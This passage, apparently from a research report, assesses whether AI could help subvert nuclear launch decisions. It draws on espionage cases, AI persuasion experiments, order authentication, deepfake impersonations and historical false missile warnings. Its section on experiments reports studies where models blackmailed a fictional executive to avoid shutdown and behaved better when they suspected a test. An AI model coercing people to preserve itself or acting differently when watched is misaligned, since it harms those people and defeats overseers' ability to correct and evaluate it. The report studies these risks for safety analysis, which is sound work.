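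Cooke then refused a polygraph test and obtained a lawyer, who asked for a written promise of immunity. Strategic Air Command's chief legal adviser declined to sign one. However, the trial judge found that on 9 May the adviser told the lawyer by telephone that Cooke would not be prosecuted if he disclosed everything and passed a polygraph. Cooke began making new disclosures that evening. The examiners concluded on 22 May that he had told the truth. The command did not accept that he had passed and decided to prosecute him. It later argued that the deal had covered only his first statement.

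In February 1982 the Court of Military Appeals ruled 2 to 1 that the Air Force could not court-martial Cooke (The Christian Science Monitor, *Officer facing spy charge is ruled to have immunity*, 1982). Fletcher found that the Air Force had denied Cooke due process by accepting his cooperation without correcting the promise. The court could not return the information he had given, so it ordered the trial judge to dismiss the charges. Cooke resigned his commission.

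The Air Force learned the extent of the damage only after it offered him a way out, though the outcome looks lenient for someone who gave missile secrets to the Soviet Union. If the court had let the Air Force break its promise, the next officer in trouble would have had less reason to talk. In the Navy's case, Horton pleaded guilty under an agreement that gave him immunity after the trial, and investigators could then question him for up to six months. The Navy got both a conviction and a damage assessment. This approach works for someone already in custody, but it would do little to encourage an officer whom nobody yet suspects to report a blackmailer.

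### David Slater

David Slater was a retired Army lieutenant colonel working as an Air Force civilian at Strategic Command. The Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Disclose Unlawfully Classified National* describes how he shared secrets in 2022 with someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. Slater had a Top Secret clearance and attended classified briefings on Russia's invasion. His contact regularly asked him for sensitive information and called him her "secret informant love" and "secret agent".

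From about February to April 2022, Slater used the site's messaging service to send information classified as Secret, including details of military targets and Russian capabilities. Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* reports that he also passed on US officials' travel plans. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of conspiring to disclose national defence information. In exchange, prosecutors dropped two other counts, according to the Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years for sharing classified* (2025). In October a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $25,000 fine.

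Published accounts of the case describe flattery and affection but no threats. Slater's contact may also have deceived him about who she was. But he knew that he was disclosing secrets, and the US attorney for Nebraska pointed out that his military experience should have made him suspicious.

Slater's case is the most relevant of these to what an AI system could do, because he and his contact communicated in written messages and her claims about herself were enough to keep the relationship going. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could talk an officer into a launch, because Slater shared what he had heard in briefings, which he could do without a code or a colleague's help.

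## What experiments show about AI blackmail and persuasion

Slater's contact used only written messages, which a large language model can produce cheaply and without tiring. Whether an AI system could push a launch officer into something worse than leaking depends on what the system would do and how the officer would respond. Researchers have studied AI blackmail with imaginary victims, and AI persuasion with real people on matters much less serious than a nuclear launch.

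### A threat in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*. The study tested models working as agents, able to take actions such as sending emails without a person approving each one. The researchers invented a company, gave a model control of a company email account and assigned it a harmless business goal. The model could learn from the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that the same executive was having an affair.

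Many of the 16 models tested blackmailed the executive without being told to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then made the threat anyway.

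The rates depended heavily on the set-up. Some models misbehaved when they faced only a threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. When the researchers removed both, the models did not blackmail anyone. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. In another variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

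Anthropic acknowledged that the setup was artificial. The researchers removed the less harmful options, so that a model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which may have suggested to the model that it should connect them. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

Even so, the study is good evidence for one part of the scenario, that a model can resort to blackmail on its own while pursuing an ordinary goal. It doesn't show how often a person would give in, because the executive was fictional. Canceling a software replacement is also a much smaller demand than launching a nuclear strike.

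### Models that recognise the test

Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and the test has become harder to use. Anthropic expanded it to three types of scenario, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. When it released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it chose not to publish the full results. Anthropic explained that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had before it (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company suspected that the model also recognised the test in many runs where it made no such remark.

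A low blackmail rate on such a test could mean that a model would not blackmail anyone, or only that it behaves well when it thinks researchers are watching. The gap between 55% and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4 shows how much a model's belief that it is being tested could affect the rate.

Developers therefore rely more on other evidence, such as monitoring models at work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that monitoring inside the company found no overtly malicious actions, which would presumably include blackmail, and no long-running strategic deception. The model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and it did so to finish a user's task. But after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm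 from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Models' ability to recognize tests remains a problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the versions released in November voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. There is no published evidence that current Claude models spontaneously coerce people, but the tests that might reveal this have become less reliable.

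A human attacker would need only a model that followed instructions, even if it had no bad aims of its own. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a critical LessWrong review of the system card, notes that the share of safe responses to requests about influence operations fell from 79% for Fable 5 to 65% for Fable 5.1. Safeguards also matter less if an attacker has a copy of the model and can train them away.

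### Out-persuading the experts

The best evidence on how people respond comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whose minds the persuaders tried to change. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

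AI won against every group of human opponents, even though the researchers had sought out strong ones. They ran a persuasion tournament to find talented members of the public and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
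|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner was making things up. If the advantage comes from producing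 text quickly, AI might lose much of it in a spoken conversation, which the experiments did not cover.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

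These effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about attempts to change an officer's loyalties over a long period, but less reassuring about someone who must decide within minutes of hearing a false claim, when the effect would still be near its peak.

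### Cost, scale, patience and tailoring

AI could give an attacker four advantages over a human blackmailer or recruiter, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The clearest difference between AI and human persuaders is cost. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an AI conversation with six replies as long as those in the experiment would cost roughly 20 cents. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. AI makes the message cheap to produce, but does much less to get it to someone who isn't looking for it. Hackenburg's participants had signed up for the experiment, whereas a missile crew member would have reason to be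 suspicious of a stranger who wanted to talk about their work.

Because AI conversations cost little, one attacker could run thousands at once. Models from several companies can persuade people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But scale helps more in an election, where a small average shift across millions of people can decide the result, than against a small force whose members are supposed to report attempts to recruit them.

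The evidence suggests that an attacker would gain little from slow, covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave chatbots to 3,160 people for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate.

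That result is evidence against an AI persuading someone by gradually introducing arguments into their everyday chatbot use. It is weaker evidence against manipulation through a false friendship, because the chatbot in the experiment waited for a topic to come up, while Slater's contact courted him and kept asking for secrets. An experiment on whether AI could build that kind of trust would be more relevant to launch officers than further experiments on economic policy, but much harder to run ethically.

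The evidence only partly supports the idea that tailoring a message to its listener makes AI more persuasive. Experiments in 2025 with almost 77,000 people found that giving a model personal details about its listener added less to its persuasiveness than how its developers had trained and prompted it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so it did well with most kinds of people without needing a special approach for each. Blackmail, however, depends on a damaging fact about a particular person. In the Anthropic study, the models found such a fact in a handful of emails and worked out how to use it, but the researchers had put it there for them to find.

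There is little evidence so far of what these abilities can do outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to persuasion better than any human's, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. This is a fair challenge, although successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder than the experiments suggest. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the experiments were designed to measure persuasion, but an attacker could also use deception and threats.

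### Thresholds for harmful manipulation

Some developers have set thresholds at which they would treat a model's ability to influence people as a severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) added one in September 2025. In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model that could reliably talk military officers into crimes would surely qualify.

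The company labels the threshold "exploratory" and describes research on the subject as nascent. It recommends only moderate security for a model that crosses it, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That assumption seems reasonable for propaganda but poorly suited to a nuclear crisis, where the harm could follow within the hour. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

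Google DeepMind (2026) has tested its models' ability to manipulate people in experiments with human participants. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. They then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act. This design separately measures how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it unprompted, while the blackmail study could measure only how often a model attempts it.

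*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic's two tiers of AI capability for influence campaigns. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change a target's beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. These interpersonal skills are close to what an AI system would need to cultivate a launch officer.

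In July 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that a version without safeguards fell well short of being able to run an influence operation autonomously. The released model kept refusing to take part. In September, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the Tier 2 range. The two results come from different models, so they do not measure two months of progress. Anthropic called the September result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to reveal differences between strong models, and its targets were simulated people.

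The LessWrong review objects that a company should not dismiss a passed test as too weak, and argues that Anthropic should treat the model as Tier 2 until it can show otherwise. That seems right as a rule for deciding on safeguards, since wrongly assuming a model is safe would do much more harm than wrongly assuming it is dangerous. But Anthropic's reservation still matters for predicting how people would behave, because a simulated target giving way to a model may be weak evidence of how a trained officer would respond.

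### From a £1 donation to a launch

Even the donation experiment was very different from a launch. Its participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and at worst they would give a pound to a well-known charity. A launch officer would have to commit an extremely serious crime, contrary to years of training, next to a colleague with a duty to stop it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to higher stakes, or to people who would not have opted into such a conversation. They also note that a persuasive system may never reach its target, because security checks control access to many communications networks.

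Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations could get people to do things such as sign petitions. Even for these low-stakes actions, the size of the effect on opinions did not reliably predict the effect on behaviour. Conversations packed with information changed opinions most but were less effective at producing action. A 13-point shift on a policy question therefore should not be scaled down to estimate the chance that an officer would obey.

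Averages can also understate the danger, because an attacker does not need to sway the typical officer. One unusual person out of many might be enough, and cheap AI conversations would help the attacker reach many people. This approach is limited because people can report it. Suppose an attacker contacts people one after another, each person complies with probability *p* and reports the contact with probability *r*, and the first report ends the attempt. Even with no limit on the number of people contacted, the chance that someone complies before anyone reports is *p* / (*p* + *r*). If one person in 1,000 would comply and half would report, the chance is about 0.2%. If only one in 20 would report, it is about 2%.

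The numbers are invented, and getting one officer to comply would still leave an attacker far from a launch. But the calculation suggests that the reporting rate matters a great deal against an attacker with unlimited patience, and that commanders could raise that rate without knowing anything about the AI system involved. A single report might not end an attempt as quickly as the formula assumes, though, as the delay in Cooke's case showed.

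## Sending a launch crew a false order

An attacker who cannot talk a launch officer into a crime could try sending a false order to make the launch look like the officer's duty. Crews guard against this with authentication, which works very differently from how people normally recognise each other.

### How a crew tells a real order from a false one

John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, counts sending the forces "an authenticated Presidential decision" among the basic functions of nuclear command and control. The decision travels as an emergency action message. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed lists the steps after transmission as receipt, decoding, validation, authentication and verification, followed by any unlocking the weapon needs. The crew authenticates the message by checking it against secret material the crew already holds under seal.

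None of these steps involves recognising a voice or a face. A phone call to the control centre from a general both officers had known for years, urging them to launch, would not count as an order.

According to the official definition in NIST's *Nuclear Command and Control Information Assurance Material*, the secret material is meant to guard against unauthorised use and to ensure that a weapon can be released when the President directs it.

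Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* connects presidential control of nuclear weapons with the development of authentication codes that are "unconditionally secure", meaning that no amount of computing power helps a forger. In the simplest version, sender and receiver share a random value in advance and use it only once, because anyone who intercepts it then knows it. If there are *N* equally likely values, a forger with a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/*N*. A random value can't be calculated, so with a million possible values, even the most capable AI system would have a one-in-a-million chance. The Pentagon does not publish how far today's system relies on codes of this kind.

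The security of such codes depends on the people who produce the secret values, deliver them and keep them sealed, rather than on mathematics. A forger who could not guess a value might try to get it from one of those people.

There is also little public evidence about how well crews perform the check. Where feasible, missile test flights begin with an exercise message, so that they test the crew as well as the missile. But Hayes points out that when Strategic Command calculates whether a weapon will reach its target, it assumes the order was properly issued. Its measure of crew performance covers how reliably crews act on valid orders, which is a different skill from rejecting invalid ones. Crews may be excellent at both, but the results of their tests are classified.

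### Fake executives and fake ministers

Deepfakes have tricked people into trusting impostors several times. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million, or $25 million.

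The employee rightly doubted the message but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar colleagues on the call. Seeing several people would normally be better evidence than seeing one, but here a single forger had faked them all.

Impersonators have also targeted senior politicians. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who then chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked politically loaded questions, including whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin grew suspicious, ended the call and told the authorities.

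In the summer of 2025, the State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. The impostor contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The attempts were crude and failed, officials told the Associated Press, but they showed how easily an impostor can start a conversation with a foreign minister.

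The Arup case is the most useful comparison with a launch crew because the deception succeeded. The employee could already move the money, so a false belief was enough. A crew that completely believed a deepfake would still have a message that failed its checks and would still lack the enabling codes. Even a perfect copy of the President's voice would not change that, because it would contain no codes.

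Voices and faces matter more near the top of the chain, where the President talks to people before anyone writes a coded message. The President has to give an identifying code, but presidents have been careless with the card that carries it. Knight-Boyle recounts that after the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. A stranger who found the card would still have to join an official conference as the President, among people who know him. A convincing imitation of his voice or face would make that easier, but the impostor would still need the code.

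Deepfakes are also more dangerous where someone has discretion to skip a check. An assistant who can waive a rule for an impatient boss might be fooled into waiving it by a convincing deepfake of the boss. The sensible defence is a rule with no exception for rank. The authentication of launch orders comes close to this, since it applies to commanders even in an emergency.

### What a forger would have to obtain

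To deceive a crew, a false order would need valid codes and a channel the crew trusts, or the help of someone with access to both. The "critical" positions in the Department of Defense's reliability manual include people with access to both the coding and authentication processes and a means of transmitting orders. They also include people who produce the documents and equipment for coding and authentication, and people who receive and distribute sealed authenticators.

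The same category covers anyone who could damage what the manual calls "near-single-point-failure elements" of the command system, parts whose failure could come close to disabling it. The department therefore does not assume that every important function has several independent backups. It limits all posts in the reliability programme to the minimum the mission requires, and officials must review the need for them each year. A "critical" rating reflects how seriously the department takes a post, but it is not evidence of how the person holding it would respond to pressure.

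The crew would have trouble detecting a fraud that began further up the chain of command. If staff at a command centre were tricked into believing that the President had ordered a launch, and sent a message with the proper codes, the crew would receive the same message as in a real war. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, discussing launch orders in *Authenticating the Authenticators* (2011), wrote that any chain of authentication "ultimately rests on trust". The crew can only check that the message came from a sender with the right secrets, and must rely on the people at each earlier link to have done their own checks properly.

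### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found

A question about the codes themselves arose on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company to flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

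The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The NSA's own news release was more alarming than the joint statement. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

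The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, also supported a faster switch but wanted organisations to stay measured (The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, cites The New York Times as reporting that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies defended such research in their statement, arguing that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway.

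Nothing public connects the discoveries to nuclear orders, and the companies' statement does not mention nuclear systems. The nearest official link is the NSA's advice on "national security systems", a broad category that includes military command and control and weapons equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The advice may therefore cover some equipment used for nuclear command, along with much else. The NSA told operators to find and remove encryption methods that it had never approved for these systems, and Matishak and Martin note that its guidance does not describe those methods as broken. In International Business Times UK's *Ex-Trump Official Miles Taylor Warns US Is 'Never Less Prepared'*, a former Homeland Security official lists "nuclear secrets" among the things that encryption protects, but that remark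 is about keeping information confidential, not about launch orders.

This silence is weak evidence of safety, since no government would announce a flaw in its nuclear codes before repairing it. There are two better reasons to doubt that the discoveries would let someone forge an order. First, a mathematical advance does not help anyone guess a random value that is used only once, so if crews authenticate orders with such values, the discoveries would not affect that step. Second, secrecy and authenticity are separate properties. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, but reading an old message would not by itself enable them to write a new one that a crew would accept.

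General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He said he could not effectively explain why the communications system worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier along different pathways. A system that old may depend little on the cryptography that protects the modern internet, but it may also be difficult to examine and replace quickly if the NSA found a problem in it.

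### Harold Hering's question

Even flawless authentication would prove only who sent an order, not that the order is wise or that the President's reason for giving it is true. The system's designers accepted this limit. The Congressional Research Service quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that they built the system for "speed and decisiveness" and not "to debate the decision".

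In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to become a missile launch officer, asked during a class how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force's position was that a launch officer did not need to know. It removed him from the training. He contested the decision, but a board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and his military career ended.

The Air Force had a serious argument against requiring every crew to be satisfied about the President's state of mind before obeying. Under such a rule, an enemy could hope that enough crews would hesitate. Two young officers underground are also badly placed to judge this, and a wrong guess could block a legitimate order during an attack.

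But that argument only explains why the crew should not decide, without identifying anyone else who would. Hering was asking whether some check existed further up, and had not refused to launch. Officials could confirm the President's identity and advise him, but had no formal power to overrule him. By removing Hering, the Air Force also taught other trainees that the question was dangerous to ask. An organisation that wants its officers to report suspicious approaches has reasons not to punish them for asking whether orders are sound.

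A check on sanity would in any case not catch a sane president who ordered retaliation because of a false report of an attack.

### The disputed order on Okinawa

In one account, a crew did not launch its missiles even though the order had passed the checks. The account comes from a 2015 article by Aaron Tovish in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, based on the memories of John Bordne, a former airman. Bordne had served with nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles on Okinawa, then under American administration. He said that an order to launch four missiles arrived in the early hours of 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, and that its codes matched.

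According to Bordne, Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at the site, thought something was wrong. Bassett would have expected the military to raise its alert to the highest level before a nuclear strike, but it had not, and only one of the four targets was in the Soviet Union. A lieutenant responsible for other missiles wanted to go ahead, so Bassett sent armed airmen to stop him. Bassett then pressed the operations centre either to raise the alert level or to cancel the order, and the order was cancelled.

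Several other veterans of the Mace force told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes later in 2015 that the event never happened and that details of the account did not fit the procedures they had followed. They also found it hard to believe that an incident involving several crews could have stayed secret for so long among men who lived and worked together. Bordne was recalling events from more than 50 years earlier. Bassett had died in 2011 and could not give his version, and Tovish's article included no official record of the order.

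Given these objections, Bordne's account should not count as an established near-launch. Secrecy could explain the missing records, and former colleagues at other sites might not have known what happened at his. But secrecy could explain missing records of almost anything, and a claim this extraordinary should not rest mainly on one man's memory.

If the story is true, the codes failed to stop a false order, and an officer caught it because it did not fit what he knew about the world outside. His judgement would be encouraging, but it relied on that mismatch being visible. A crew that received an order with valid codes after days of worsening crisis, with the alert already at its highest level, would have much less reason to telephone to check it.

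## False attack warnings and how they were recognised

There is no public record of anyone trying to trick a nuclear-armed state into retaliating against an imaginary attack. But faulty equipment and human mistakes have caused false attack warnings several times, and how officers responded is the best available evidence on whether a deliberate fake could succeed. That evidence is imperfect because a deceiver, unlike a broken computer, might react when someone starts checking the warning.

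### The attack that appeared on every screen

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD showed Soviet missiles approaching North America. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that obtains declassified records, puts the number at 1,400. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), by a former Union of Concerned Scientists contributor, explains why the warning was so convincing. It looked like an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles, and it did not seem to be a local glitch because several sites could see it.

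Officers began to act on the warning. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a President would command a nuclear war, without the President on board. Within minutes, officers found that the satellites and radars themselves showed no launches.

The missiles came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and its output had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

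Three command centres seemed to confirm the attack, but all were showing data from the same computers. Officers could detect the error only by checking the sensors directly.

A well-known story about the alarm shows that a telephone call can spread an error as well as correct it. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounted in a memoir what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, rang at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom rang back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

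The story may not be accurate. Gates placed it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980. Odom's declassified notes from the time raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. If the call did happen, Brzezinski's request for confirmation initially made things worse, because Odom's second call passed on more of the same bad data.

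### The chip that put twos in place of zeros

The alarms of 1980 were less convincing. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to other command posts reporting that "000" missiles had been launched. On 3 June, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200.

Within two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. But according to a declassified memo held by the National Security Archive, no other command centre's display showed any missiles. The sensors showed nothing unusual either, and commanders called off the alert. The President's command aircraft had moved into position for take-off but stayed on the ground. A similar aircraft in the Pacific did take off, for reasons that remain unclear.

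The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers to look for it. Some bomber crews started their engines again. According to a 1980 White House memo to Brzezinski, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, officers resolved the warning this time without calling a formal threat conference.

Such conferences were fairly routine. Duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup command post would telephone each other to compare what they could see. According to a memo in the National Security Archive's collection, they quickly dismissed most alarms. The calls worked well in June 1980 because the posts had different information. In November 1979, comparing screens would not have exposed the false alarm, because they all showed an attack.

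Officials who are used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent about them. The declassified memo from June 1980 also mentions this danger.

### Why a second kind of sensor helps

Satellites and radars are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. Sunlight can set off a false alarm in a satellite's heat sensor, but it does not produce a radar echo. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon and reported a missile attack, but a heat sensor would not register the Moon as a rocket engine.

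Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two kinds of sensor has a one-in-1,000 chance of showing a false attack in a given period. If their faults are independent, the chance that both show one is one in a million. Now suppose a shared computer also has a one-in-10,000 chance of inserting a false attack into both sets of data. The total chance becomes about 100 times higher, or roughly one in 10,000, even though the sensors are just as reliable. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both started in the computers that handled warning data, while the sensors were working.

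Comparing satellite and radar data also takes time, because radars detect missiles later than satellites do. In the meantime, if radar shows nothing, there may be no attack, or it may be too early for radar to detect one.

The danger can be unclear even when both sensors are right. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands area, which was not unusual. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat conference and then ended it. More sensors could have confirmed that the missile was real, but the officers needed to know where it was going.

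Software may help operators recognise some false warnings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi adds that AI could also spot faulty sensors, but may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. If one program combines the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, an error in that program could look like agreement between independent sensors, so operators would need to be able to check each sensor separately.

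### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported American missile launches. Relations between the two countries were very poor. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

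Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. As Russia Matters recounts, he expected a real American attack to be massive, but the system showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed no sign of an attack. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches, and engineers rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

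Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, a typical example, says only that his decision "may have" done so. Specialists in Soviet forces who dispute this version accept Petrov's account of what he did, but disagree about what the Soviet Union would have done if he had confirmed the alarm.

Petrov could neither order a launch nor block one. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and there were at least three more levels of assessment above him, ending with the General Staff. Soviet forces were also not organised to fire on warning alone. On this account, the country's leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, and would have launched only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

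This makes it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented a satellite fault from starting a nuclear war. But nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted to a confirmed alarm in such a tense month, and he could not be sure either. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment instead of a person, so reporting that the computer was wrong took courage.

Petrov's doubts were useful because he knew what a real attack should look like and noticed that the alarm did not match. The same reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed a huge attack, which is what American officers expected a real one to look like.

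### A notice that never arrived and a drill that sounded real

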